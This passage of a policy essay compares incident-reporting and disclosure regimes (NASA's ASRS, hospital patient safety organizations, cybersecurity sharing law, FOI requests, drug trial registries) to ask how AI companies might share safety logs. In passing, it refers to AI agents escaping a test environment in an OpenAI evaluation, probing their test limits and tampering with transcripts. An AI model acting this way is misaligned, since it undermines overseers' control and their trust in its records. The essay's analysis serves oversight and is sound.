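Another disadvantage of disclosure, Arnold and Llerena argue, is that as long as reporting remains almost entirely voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. They give no data for this, but the response to OpenAI's first notice about the breach shows how it could happen. Commentators asked how hard it had been to escape the test environment, what instructions the agents had received, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. They could not have asked these questions about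 an incident another company had kept secret.

This seems to contradict the unravelling result, in which silent companies attract the most suspicion, but both can be right, depending on what outsiders already know. A company's silence looks bad if they know that an incident happened and that the company has the logs. If they don't know that anything happened, they don't notice the silence. This is probably the case for most incidents inside an AI company's own network.

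The Hugging Face breach is a poor test of the penalty for voluntary disclosure, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was studying its own logs, so OpenAI risked exposure if it said nothing. A better test would compare companies that disclosed an incident with companies whose similar incidents came out later in some other way, and count the inquiries, lawsuits and lost customers in each group. Companies that disclosed no incidents would be a misleading comparison group, because some of them may have had none to disclose.

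The penalty matters for the Frontier Model Forum's proposal to leave near-misses and early warning signs mostly to voluntary channels. The Forum argues that companies would share fewer warnings voluntarily if they had to report too many kinds of events. But outsiders rarely hear of a near-miss any other way, so a company that expects scrutiny has the least reason to volunteer one. The Forum proposes keeping such sharing among trusted members, which would reduce the penalty but wouldn't help an auditor who isn't one of them.

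### Customers, insurers and investors

Some outsiders can reward disclosure or punish silence. Bertomeu and colleagues allow for this by letting the cost of disclosure fall below zero. If a customer offered a contract worth 0.1 to any company that shows its record, the net cost in the example would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, and the threshold would fall from 0.4 to 0.2. If the contract were worth more than 0.2, even companies with very bad records would disclose.

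*On closed-door AI safety research* points out that business customers care about safety and reliability. Their demands may do little for the public, though, because a company can show a large customer its record in confidence and still refuse an auditor. The more customers will pay for safety, the more a company also gains by keeping its methods secret from competitors.

Insurers can refuse to pay until they see a written report, but the cybersecurity study by Schwarcz and colleagues suggests that they rarely get one. An insurer has little leverage unless the policy requires access to records, and a company that can buy cover elsewhere may not accept that requirement.

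Companies seem to disclose more to investors than to auditors. Bertomeu and colleagues examined managers' earnings forecasts and found many that contained bad news, which models with a single fixed cost of disclosure would rule out. They explain this by supposing that the cost differs between companies and that outsiders can't see it. A company with an unusually low cost may reveal a bad forecast that another would hide. Earnings are an easier case than logs, however, because investors will see the actual results within months, whereas an auditor may never find out about an alert.

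Pressure to disclose should also grow as people worry more about what silent companies might be hiding. If the companies' scores ranged from 0 to 2 rather than 0 to 1, a disclosure cost of 0.2 would keep only one company in five silent. Bertomeu and colleagues find that where disastrous outcomes are common enough, all companies may disclose despite a moderate cost. Outsiders would then rate silent companies so low that even a company with a fairly bad record would disclose it to show that it was not hiding a disaster. Silence might therefore increasingly hurt AI companies whose own leaders warn of catastrophe, if outsiders know there is a record to ask for.

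### Who does the calculating?

No one at a large AI company both knows the record and bears all the consequences of showing it, yet these models represent the company as one person who does. The engineer who has the log may fear being fired for sharing it, and she gets little of the credit if the company's reputation improves. A lawyer gets blamed for a lawsuit but not for an auditor's frustration. Each can make a sensible choice, and the company may still withhold a record it would have done better to share. Sandhaus and colleagues found that data sharing was political even within companies.

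One could repair the theory by adding up the burdens on each person. Bertomeu and colleagues mention one that managers bear privately, such as their own time and effort. But if a colleague's disapproval counts as a burden, the calculated view includes the cultural one, and evidence can no longer separate them. And if different teams hold different parts of the record, as in Vaughan's account of NASA, perhaps nobody knows enough to make the calculation.

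A more damaging objection is that the theory can explain almost anything. If a company discloses, we can say that disclosure did it little harm, and if it doesn't, that the harm would have been too great. Even knowing the average loss from disclosure wouldn't be enough to predict which companies disclose. Suppose disclosure takes 40 per cent off each company's score instead of a fixed 0.2. The average loss across all companies is still 0.2, but now every company discloses, because a company at any threshold keeps 60 per cent of its score by disclosing, while outsiders rate the silent companies below it at only 50 per cent of that score.

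The same costs can even produce different outcomes. In one example from Bertomeu and colleagues, three levels of disclosure are stable at the same fixed cost, and at the middle level companies disclose more when the cost rises. They restore the expected pattern, in which disclosure falls as the cost rises, by adding a rule that selects the outcome with the least disclosure, but this requires an assumption about how outsiders interpret silence. Their estimates from earnings forecasts don't remove the difficulty, because they infer the costs from what companies disclosed.

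To test the theory, researchers would have to measure how much disclosing a record would hurt a company without relying on whether the company disclosed it. They could record whether the company faced a lawsuit at the time, how many competitors sold a similar product, or whether the record concerned an unreleased model. If companies withheld the more damaging records more often than other records covered by the same rules, that would support the view that withholding is a calculated choice.

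### What would change a calculating company's mind

Some changes would alter a company's costs without changing any rule or habit. These are useful because the three views expect different responses.

| Change | Formal barrier | Institutional culture | Calculated withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders learn that a particular log exists | No effect, because the same rules apply | Little effect at first | More disclosure, because the company can't pretend to have nothing |
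| A major competitor starts showing auditors its logs | No effect | Slow imitation as expectations shift | Quick imitation by companies with good records |
| A large customer requires suppliers to show incident records | No effect where a law forbids it | Reluctant compliance, with little change for anyone else | Disclosure to that customer, and to others only if it is cheap |
| The company releases the model that a log describes | No effect unless a rule covered unreleased models | Little effect | More disclosure, because competitors can now study the model themselves |

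A company that refuses to show auditors even harmless records may be acting out of habit, but it may also have thought ahead. If it showed them every harmless alert and refused only the embarrassing ones, they could infer from each refusal that something was wrong. A company that expects many requests can avoid this by refusing them all, though each refusal will still raise some suspicion.

A blanket refusal could therefore come from either habit or calculation, and the company's response to changed circumstances can help distinguish them. Managers who chose the policy deliberately should be able to say what it protects, and should drop it once a customer offers enough or competitors' openness makes silence look worse. If staff keep refusing after the reasons no longer apply, and can't say what those reasons were, habit is the better explanation.

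## What happens when reports are protected from punishment and lawsuits

If legal risk is the main reason companies withhold records, they should share them fairly quickly once that risk is removed. American lawmakers and regulators have tried removing it in aviation, hospitals and cybersecurity. Pilots and other aviation workers have submitted more than two million reports. More than half of general hospitals joined the scheme Congress set up for them, but only a small fraction of their reports reached the national database. In cybersecurity, the amount of information shared through the main federal channel fell and then rose about tenfold while the law stayed the same.

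### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic controller's clearance on the way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA (2021), a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, but no system existed for warning other airlines. *Secret is safe*, an article from the pilots' and aircraft owners' association AOPA, adds that United also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which said it didn't know what to do with the information.

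The FAA started its own reporting scheme in May 1975. By AOPA's account, it had received no reports after six months. The FAA enforces aviation rules and can fine pilots or suspend their licences, so pilots who reported a mistake were admitting it to the agency that could punish them. The pilots' union told the FAA that the agency "cannot be the recipient of the information" and proposed that reports go to NASA, which has no power over pilots. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976. In its first quarter, ASRS received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 bulletins about possible hazards, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early summary of its work.

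It is hard to say how much of this was due to immunity. AOPA reports that the FAA's deputy administrator, James Dow, insisted on strong immunity for people who reported, so the incentive to report may have changed at the same time as the recipient of the reports. But NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists a 1975 Federal Register notice among the documents that govern immunity and confidentiality. The FAA's failed scheme therefore probably offered some immunity too, in which case the change of recipient mattered more.

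The system works much as it did then. A pilot, controller, mechanic, dispatcher or cabin crew member fills out a form describing what happened and sends it to NASA online or by post. Within five working days, two analysts read the report and decide how to handle it. If it describes a hazard, NASA can send an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it. Analysts combine reports about the same event. They may also phone the reporter with questions, which they can do only because the form still has a name on it.

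They then remove the strip with the name and address from the top of the form and return it to the reporter as proof of filing. They also disguise details in the text, so an airport may appear as "ZZZ". Finally, NASA destroys the original and adds coded versions of selected reports, about 7 per cent of the total according to AOPA, to a public database.

The immunity is narrower than pilots might hope. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the case meets four conditions:

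- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or evidence that the pilot lacks the necessary competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot learned or should have learned of it.

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. If fear of the FAA had been the only obstacle, most of that increase should have come at once. Some of the later growth has other causes, such as online forms and reports sent through airlines' own safety programmes. But we would also expect a slow rise over decades if pilots had to learn from one another that NASA kept its promises. That pattern fits the cultural view better than the formal one.

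Eisenbraun's law review article *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* asked whether immunity was the system's vital provision. It can't be for many reporters, because about 42 per cent of reports don't involve broken rules, according to AOPA. These people may report because they can see results. In 2023, after an alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. After another alert, the FAA agreed to correct a mismatch between two charts. NASA can't order such changes, but it had sent 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023 and publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons from the reports.

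The number of reports is a poor measure of safety because it depends on who chooses to report. The aviation reference page *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that people often wrongly treat the reports as a statistically valid sample. But ASRS has few critics as a way of getting people to report. The Aerospace Corporation studied it for the US nuclear regulator, which was considering a similar scheme, and judged it successful, fairly cheap and broadly acceptable across aviation.

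### What airlines share from flight recorders

An ASRS report is one person's account, written after the event, so it resembles an incident record more than a log. Flight recorders are closer to AI logs because they automatically record an aircraft's speed, height and controls throughout a flight. Many airlines download this data after ordinary flights and search it for events such as overly fast approaches.

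American airlines voluntarily give the FAA aggregate data from approved programmes. In return, under a 2001 rule, the agency will not use data from these programmes to punish the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Another programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, has pooled data from many airlines since 2007. The non-profit MITRE runs it, and an airline can compare its own record with the whole group's without seeing a particular competitor's flights.

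Flight recorder data shows what an aircraft did but often not why. Many monitoring programmes therefore encourage crews to write to their airline when data from their flight triggers an alert, according to the same reference page. An AI agent's transcript may need less added explanation if it includes the agent's reasoning text.

These programmes suggest that competitors will pool logs if a neutral body holds them and the regulator agrees not to punish anyone for what they contain. But the regulator sees trends rather than individual flights. An AI auditor with the same access might learn how often agents at several companies probed the limits of their test environments, but would not see staff messages about OpenAI's June 27 alert. Pooling may also be harder for AI companies because their tests and tools differ more than two airlines' Boeing 737s do.

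### Hospitals' privileged reports

*To Err Is Human*, a report on medical errors, prompted Congress to pass the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act in 2005. Under the Act, a hospital can contract with a "patient safety organization", which collects reports of harm and near-misses and advises on how to prevent them. Health insurers, regulators and the bodies that accredit hospitals can't take this role.

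The Act makes the reports privileged, with limited exceptions. The privilege covers data and analysis that a hospital prepares for and sends to its patient safety organization. It does not cover medical records, bills or other original information about a patient. A similar law for AI companies might protect an analysis of why staff let the ExploitGym run continue, but a court could still obtain the alert and the transcripts.

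The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services surveyed 600 general hospitals for a 2019 report, *Patient Safety Organizations*. The report found that more than half of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and 80 per cent of those said its feedback and analysis had helped prevent further harm. Nearly all the hospitals that did not take part said the programme duplicated other safety work.

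Patient safety organisations can pass reports on to a national database meant to find patterns that no single hospital could see. A contractor first removes identifying details, and federal health agencies never see the identifiable version. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) found that in 2022 only 3 of 44 organisations working with hospitals had sent the database anything. The database received 200,110 reports that year, while one organisation told the inspector general that it collects 500,000 a year.

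The same statute protects a report when a hospital shares it with its own organisation and when the organisation passes it on to the database, so the privilege can't explain why the second step is rare. One reason is that the database accepts only a standard format, which about half of the organisations don't use. Experts also told the inspector general that the organisations lacked a business case for sending reports, because the database mostly produced broad trends that were of little help to a hospital. This fits the calculated view, since sharing took work and brought little benefit.

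Some hospitals also distrusted the protection. They feared that the department would pass their reports to the agency that runs Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, and that the agency would punish them. State inspectors had asked some hospitals for protected reports, and state courts disagreed about what the Act covered. The inspector general interviewed only five organisations and four hospitals for the 2025 review, so we can't tell how common these fears are. But in the 2019 review, about a quarter of the hospitals that worked with an organisation found the legal uncertainty challenging.

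Someone who holds the formal view could fairly reply that the Act never removed the legal risk, because no hospital could be sure a court would uphold the privilege. Clearer protection might bring in more reports. According to HHS OIG, the agency responsible for the programme had carried out a recommendation to clarify the database's protections by March 2026. Participation over the next few years will therefore provide limited evidence of whether legal uncertainty was discouraging hospitals from reporting.

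Clearer law would solve only part of the problem, because colleagues and managers can discourage or block a report before any lawyer sees it. In a 2012 survey of 567,703 hospital staff, seven years after Congress protected hospitals' reports, 54 per cent said that reporting an event "feels like the person is being written up, not the problem", according to HealthExec's *OIG*. Hospitals' own systems also miss about half of the events that harm patients, leaving no record to share.

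Other programmes made the Act's effects harder to see. States have their own mandatory reporting systems, and Medicare adjusts hospital payments based on some kinds of harm, including falls. A hospital may therefore have to report one fall several times, in different forms, to people who use the reports for different purposes. This work discourages voluntary reports, whether or not they are privileged.

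### Cyber threats and the lapse of 2025

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers companies broader protection. It preserves legal privilege, protects trade secrets in the "cyber threat indicators" that companies share, and exempts the sharing from competition law, according to *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie. The public can't obtain the information through public-records requests, and federal agencies may use it only for cybersecurity purposes. The Act also overrides conflicting state laws, so companies have less reason than hospitals to fear state court rulings.

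An indicator is a technical detail that helps others recognise or stop an attack, such as the address of a malicious server. It usually reveals much less about the victim's mistakes than an incident record. If companies needed only legal protection before sharing information, indicators should be among the easiest things to share.

In 2016 the federal government set up a free service, Automated Indicator Sharing, to exchange indicators in real time. Participation grew in 2019 and 2020, but the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found limited progress in improving the quality of what the service shared (DHS OIG, 2022). The Record reported that the number of participants then fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that indicators fell by 93 per cent.

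The law had not changed, and the two explanations given for the fall did not involve fear of lawsuits. The inspector general blamed the agency that runs the service for having no strategy to recruit and keep participants. The agency attributed part of the fall to a federal partner that had stopped sharing because of security concerns, according to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*.

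The number of indicators shared recovered from about 1 million in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024. But a single private participant supplied 89 per cent of the public collection, according to HSToday's *OIG*, and the number of users was still 65 per cent below its 2020 peak. A total that depends so heavily on one contributor gives little encouragement to a company deciding whether to send a log to an AI regulator.

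Companies also share information outside the service, through industry groups and personal contacts. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) argues that sharing grew over the decade and that companies often relied on the Act's protections. The law firm says the Act strengthened the response to Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state-sponsored hackers who broke into American telecommunications networks. That response included sharing information with 80 other countries. The argument is reasonable, but it comes from a firm that advises companies on such matters, and it doesn't show how much companies would have shared without the Act.

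A better test came when Congress let the Act's protections lapse from October 1 to November 12, 2025, during a government shutdown. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reported that the effect on real-world sharing appeared to have been limited. If so, companies kept sharing without the safe harbour out of habit or for mutual benefit. But the lapse lasted only six weeks, and many companies probably expected Congress to restore the protections, which it did retroactively in February 2026, after a second brief lapse. A permanent repeal might have a larger effect.

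The Act now runs only until December 11, 2026. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked a longer renewal while he tries to address free speech concerns. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act to 2035, but that the Senate had not begun debating its own version when 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders on November 1. Banks and utilities are among those asking for the longer extension, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Business groups also say that Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse for finding and fixing software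 flaws, depends on the Act.

### Why pilots reported and organisations held back

| | Aviation (ASRS) | Hospitals | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | The FAA waives fines and suspensions for honest mistakes | Courts can't order disclosure of reports, with limited exceptions | Sharing brings no liability and waives no privilege |
| Who decides to share | The person who saw or made the mistake | The hospital, then its patient safety organization | The company or agency |
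| Who receives it | NASA, which has no power to punish | A chosen organisation, then a federal database | A federal agency, in the main scheme |
| What followed | About 400 reports a month at first, 8,841 a month in 2023 | More than half of hospitals joined; 3 of 44 organisations supplied the database in 2022 | Participants fell from 304 to 135 in two years |
| What else changed | The recipient, and later the ways of filing | States and Medicare asked for overlapping reports | A federal partner stopped sharing, and one company later supplied most of the data |

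Pilots and hospitals both shared reports more readily with organisations that couldn't punish them. Pilots trusted NASA more than the FAA, and hospitals trusted an organisation they had hired more than a federal department. Hospitals still feared that the department might tell Medicare, despite a written promise of confidentiality and a contractor that removed the names from reports before the department received them. This counts against having AI companies send voluntary reports to the office that enforces a frontier AI law, even if the law strictly forbids using the reports as evidence.

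Useful feedback also seems to matter. A pilot who reports a misleading chart may see it corrected. A hospital gets advice from the organisation that reads its reports, but the national database gave hospitals only broad trends. The federal cybersecurity service struggled with the quality of the indicators it shared, and some agencies didn't track how many they received, according to MeriTalk. A company that sends a log to a system that gives little useful feedback does some work and takes some risk for no obvious benefit.

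ASRS also lets individuals report without their employer's permission. The pilot who knows what happened also decides whether to report it and receives the immunity. In a hospital, a nurse may want to report an error that a manager doesn't want reported, and a lawyer may then advise against sending the report any further. AI companies have the same difficulty, because the engineer who holds a log rarely has the authority to release it.

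The FAA could offer immunity to pilots who reported to ASRS because the FAA itself was threatening to punish them. An AI engineer is more likely to fear being fired or sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. No safety agency can waive those penalties on a company's behalf, so legislators would have to prohibit them. With that protection, a system like ASRS could have let an engineer who saw the June 27 alert describe it to a neutral body without asking anyone at OpenAI.

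Anonymity would also be harder, because only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, whereas "ZZZ" could stand for any of thousands of airports. A report that an unreleased model had escaped a cyber evaluation might immediately identify the company, and its managers might know which few people could have written the report. The engineer would also be reporting from memory, while the logs stayed with the company.

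### What victims and the public could lose

Suppose an AI agent damages a company's systems after the developer's staff ignored a warning. If the developer sends its incident analysis to a protected database, other developers might learn how to prevent a repeat, but the damaged company might never find out about the warning.

Patient advocates told the inspector general that hospitals may be using the 2005 Act as a shield, for instance by reporting an event solely to stop patients and families from finding out about it. The inspector general did not establish that hospitals do this but said it would go against the Act's purpose. Most of the patient safety organizations interviewed did not accept reports from patients, so patients have little chance to add their own accounts.

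People who favour protection reply that victims lose nothing if the document would not have existed without it. This is persuasive for a candid analysis that lawyers would otherwise have told staff not to write, as they often do after data breaches. It is not persuasive for logs, which are recorded automatically with or without protection. A law that protected logs would therefore take evidence away from victims without producing new records.

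Existing schemes limit this protection. Hospitals must still give patients' lawyers the medical record, even if they have sent an analysis of the same case to a patient safety organization. ASRS immunity doesn't cover accidents or crimes, so a pilot can't avoid punishment for a crash by reporting it to NASA. An AI safe harbour could follow both rules by protecting analyses of near-misses while letting courts examine original logs and any incident that injured someone. If original logs were protected too, a company could send an embarrassing log to the protected database and then claim that nobody else may see it.

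NASA protects pilots by destroying original reports, but this would be a worse model for AI because nobody could later check a report against the form it came from. Outside auditors need to make that check, particularly when agents have tampered with transcripts. A neutral body could instead keep the originals under strict access rules, though companies would probably trust it less.

McGregor wants the AI industry to adopt aviation's "blameless" approach, in which people treat the first occurrence of a failure as a chance to learn rather than a reason to punish. This seems right for an engineer who makes an honest mistake, but it is harder to defend for a company that decided to keep running a test after a warning, especially if other people suffered the consequences. The FAA makes a similar distinction by refusing immunity for deliberate violations.

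Lawmakers could also cap a company's liability while still letting courts and victims see its records. Kierans and colleagues point to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident to the insurance available to it. They suggest that a cap could encourage AI companies to adopt rigorous documentation standards, and companies would have less reason to fear what their records show. But a cap would not reduce the harm itself, and after a large enough disaster, victims or taxpayers would have to cover losses above the cap.

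The ROOT CAUSE Act, a bill before Congress, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board to find the causes of major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board would have no power to regulate, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings. Its role would resemble NASA's, except that the board would sit inside the federal cybersecurity agency, whose own information-sharing service has struggled to keep participants. Companies' willingness to help the board would also depend on whether plaintiffs could still demand the records given to it.

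## What happens when disclosure is required by law

A legal duty to disclose adds a penalty for withholding records, unlike a safe harbour, which removes a penalty for sharing them. If formal barriers are the main obstacle, a duty should work quickly because it overrides the rules that stopped people from sharing. If the main cause is culture or self-interest, a duty should change little unless somebody enforces it.

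The frontier AI laws are too new to show what happens when disclosure is required. But English councils, drug companies, hospitals and listed companies have had disclosure duties for years, and researchers have checked what they disclose. To do this, researchers need evidence of what an organisation could have disclosed, from a source it doesn't control.

### Asking parish councils for a list of names

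Parish councils are the lowest tier of English local government, and many rely on a part-time clerk. Like other public bodies, they must answer requests under the Freedom of Information (FOI) Act within 20 working days. *Transparency at the Parish Pump* (Worthy, John and Vannoni) tested whether citing the Act makes councils more likely to answer.

In June 2015, researchers emailed 4,312 councils in 19 counties to ask for an organisation chart listing councillors and their roles. About half the councils, chosen at random, received a formal freedom of information (FOI) request. The others received an informal request that said it was not an FOI request. Both emails also asked the council to publish the chart, which the Freedom of Information Act doesn't require. The researchers sent no reminders and counted replies until August 1.

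| Council's response | Informal request | FOI request |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 90.8% | 79.7% |
| Replied without the information | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Sent a link or directions to it | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| Sent the chart | 2.8% | 7.8% |
| Sent the chart and made it public, or promised to | 0.3% | 1.6% |

The legal wording more than doubled the reply rate, from 9.2 to 20.6 per cent. Because the researchers assigned the emails at random, the wording almost certainly caused the increase. Grimmelikhuijsen, John and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with 390 requests to Dutch local government bodies. Formal requests worked better there too, according to FORRT's *Transparency at the Parish Pump*, an entry in a database of replications.

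Still, four in five English councils didn't reply to a request that the law obliged them to answer. It's hard to see what they gained by hiding the names of their councillors. Worthy and colleagues suggest that some emails went to junk folders or wrong addresses, and that many clerks had more urgent work. None of the three explanations of withholding covers this kind of neglect very well. A large AI company has lawyers and administrators to deal with formal requests, so it would have less excuse for not replying.

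A council's size and existing openness made little difference. This is some evidence against the cultural view, which implies that councils with open habits should respond better, but the researchers could measure those habits only crudely, by what each council had already put online.

The last row of the table shows that the legal wording had its largest relative effect on councils that did more than the Act required. Worthy and colleagues also take this as a sign that officials support the principle of openness, but the percentages represent about 34 councils in one group and 7 in the other, too few to say much about what officials believe.

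Officials have more reason to resist releasing a record that might embarrass them than an organisation chart, and Worthy and colleagues review several studies of how they respond to such requests. In 2012 Lewis and Wood sent 132 American federal agencies one harmless question and one potentially sensitive one. More politicised agencies responded less, and agencies were far more responsive to similar questions from a congressional oversight committee. The better response to the committee fits the calculated view, because a committee can do more to an agency than a member of the public can.

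In India, Peisakhin found that filing an information request sped up voter registration almost as effectively as paying a bribe. The officials handling the requests feared that ignoring them would damage their own careers. A fine on a large company, by contrast, may hardly affect the employee who decides to withhold a log.

Roberts examined more than a decade of provincial access laws in Canada and found poor compliance, outright resistance, too few resources and deficient record-keeping. Poor record-keeping may be neglect or a way to avoid having anything to release, and a duty to disclose existing documents does not prevent either.

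### Posting the results of drug trials

American drug law partly closes that gap by making the trial public before anyone knows its result. Under a 2007 Act and a 2016 rule, the people responsible for certain trials of drugs and medical devices must register them on ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. They must then post summary results within 12 months of the primary completion date, when they have the final data for the trial's main measure. Once a trial is registered, a company can't credibly claim that it never ran it, and outsiders know that results should follow and can see when they are late.

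*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared trials supporting approvals of neuropsychiatric drugs before and after the law required sponsors to post results. Sponsors posted results for 10 of the 101 earlier trials and all 41 later ones. They posted 32 of those 41 within 30 days of the drug's approval.

The change is large, but the law may not explain all of it. The registry had no section for results until 2008, so sponsors of the earlier trials could not have posted results there at the time. Companies also relied on these trials to get drugs approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the duty. The FDA already knew about the trials, and the companies needed its goodwill, so compliance was probably easier to get than it would be for a failed drug that a company had abandoned.

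The same comparison gives unusually direct evidence of selective disclosure. Before the duty applied, 72 of the trials had positive results, and researchers published all of them without misleading interpretations. Of the 29 trials with less favourable results, 10 went unpublished and another 7 appeared with a misleading interpretation. If staff had withheld trials out of habit, some of the positive ones should have gone unpublished too. Journals may have preferred positive trials, so companies may not have made all of these decisions, but the difference looks more like deliberate choice than habit.

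After the law began requiring companies to post trial results on the registry, researchers published all six of the less favourable trials in journals, one of them with a misleading interpretation. Six trials are too few to prove much, but journal publication may have been a side effect of the law, which did not require it. A company gains less by keeping a bad result out of a journal when anyone can look it up on the registry.

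By July 2024, ClinicalTrials.gov held more than 500,000 studies, most of them outside the legal requirements, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. The exempt studies include early safety trials of drugs, observational studies and tests of behavioural treatments.

*Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* shows what can happen when the law does not require disclosure. In October 2020, thirty leading British universities had 1,468 trials on the registry that had finished more than 395 days earlier but had no summary results. The tracking tool identified only four of them as subject to the American law. No British or European law required the universities to post results there for the others, which made up about 90 per cent of all the trials due. When the universities did post results,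 they did so an average of 981 days after the trial ended.

The tool probably undercounted legal violations, because a court had ruled that February that the duty also applied to trials from 2007 to 2017. Most of these universities posted nothing, even though they had signed up to the registry and had an international standard to follow. They had less to lose from a disappointing result than a drug company does, so habit and lack of staff time seem better explanations than self-interest. Because of that difference, the law may not explain the whole gap between their record and the drug companies' 41 out of 41.

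A legal duty to disclose also doesn't guarantee compliance. *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* cites earlier research in which many trials posted results late or never. According to the paper, the FDA could not enforce the duty with fines until the 2016 rule. The sponsors of the approved neuropsychiatric drugs mostly posted their results before then, so the prospect of a fine probably didn't persuade them.

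### Harm that hospitals don't recognise

Hospitals that treat Medicare patients must track medical errors and "adverse patient events", a term the rules don't define, and analyse their causes. The health department's inspector general checked how many events the hospitals were missing by having doctors look for harm in patients' medical records and then asking the hospitals whether their own systems had detected it.

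HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) covered a sample of 780 patients discharged in October 2008. Doctors found 302 cases of harm, and 189 hospitals answered questions about 293 of them. All 189 hospitals had an incident reporting system, but staff had reported only 40 of the 293 events (14 per cent). They had reported 2 of the 18 most serious events, which had caused death or permanent disability.

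The hospitals' administrators explained why staff had not reported the rest:

- **Not recognised as reportable:** this accounted for 62 per cent of all the events. Staff saw no mistake, expected the side effect, thought the harm was slight, or had seen the same thing too often to think of it as an incident.
- **Usually reported, but missed this time:** this accounted for 25 per cent. Administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or assumed that a colleague would file the report.

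Administrators did not list fear as a reason, but their answers were unlikely to reveal it, because they were guessing at other people's reasons and may be the people staff are afraid of. A separate 2012 survey of hospital staff suggests that fear of reporting is common.

The kinds of event staff reported are better evidence. They reported every patient fall in the sample, but only 1 of 17 events related to catheters, a common cause of infection. Nurses could expect blame for a fall at least as readily as for an infection, so fear of blame alone wouldn't explain this pattern. Hospitals often trained staff to report falls, and a fall is hard to mistake for anything else. Staff's failure to recognise harm therefore seems to have been a bigger problem than fear, though fear may have contributed.

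Hospitals had become better at recording harm by the next study. The inspector general found 299 cases of harm among 770 patients discharged in October 2018. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 of these cases in 2023. The hospitals had definitely recorded 94 of them, or 35 per cent, and had failed to record 49 per cent. For the other 16 per cent, their answers left it unclear.

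The explanations had changed little. Staff didn't consider 46 per cent of the missed events to be harm, and for another 20 per cent they couldn't separate the harm from the patient's underlying disease, according to TechTarget. For 16 per cent, they said reporting them wasn't standard practice. This last answer largely describes institutional culture, while the others resemble how NASA's engineers came to see booster damage as an acceptable part of flying.

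OpenAI's on-call staff may have done something similar when they let the June 27 run continue. A duty to report incidents would not have helped if nobody present thought the run was an incident.

#### Known events that hospitals still didn't report

Hospitals must also report some kinds of harm to outside bodies. Medicare requires reports of certain infections, and in 2018 about half of the states required reports of specified serious events. *Few adverse events reported to state systems* describes an earlier finding that about 12 per cent of harm events met state reporting requirements but hospitals reported only 1 per cent. The inspector general thought at the time that hospitals had mainly failed to identify the events, rather than neglected to report events they knew about.

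HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) casts doubt on that explanation. It covers only the 94 events that hospitals had recorded in their own systems. Hospitals were required to report 15 of these externally and reported five. They reported four of the nine events due to the federal infection system and one of the eight due to states. Two events were due to both. In two of the seven events that hospitals did not report to states, the harm contributed to a patient's death.

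Some of these failures to report came from confusion. One hospital didn't report an infection because staff thought the patient had arrived with it, but doctors who reviewed the case found that the infection had developed more than three days after admission. Other hospitals couldn't tell whether they had sent a report, and the inspector general counted those events as unreported. These could be honest mistakes, but the first one spared the hospital from reporting an infection for which it might be blamed, and the review doesn't show whether hospitals mistakenly reported events they didn't have to report as often.

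Hospitals voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79 events, about 9 per cent, compared with a third of those the law required them to report. As with the English councils, disclosure was more common where it was required, but most of the required disclosures were still not made. The hospital figures are only suggestive, because the law required reports on very few events (15), those events involved different kinds of harm, and the count of voluntary reports excludes privileged reports sent to patient safety organizations.

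Nursing homes failed to report 43 per cent of falls that caused major injury and hospitalisation among residents enrolled in Medicare, according to the title of a September 2025 report listed in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*. Staff can hardly miss a fall that puts a resident in hospital, so failure to recognise incidents is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Poor administration could account for the missing reports, as could reluctance to report a serious injury to an outside authority.

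Hospitals that breach the federal duty by not routinely reporting certain events can lose 1 per cent of their Medicare payments, but only if someone notices the missing reports. The inspector general found these cases by having doctors read patients' records years later, which regulators don't do for every hospital. In the 2012 study, accrediting bodies said they looked at how hospitals used their incident data and would examine how hospitals collected it only if other evidence pointed to a problem.

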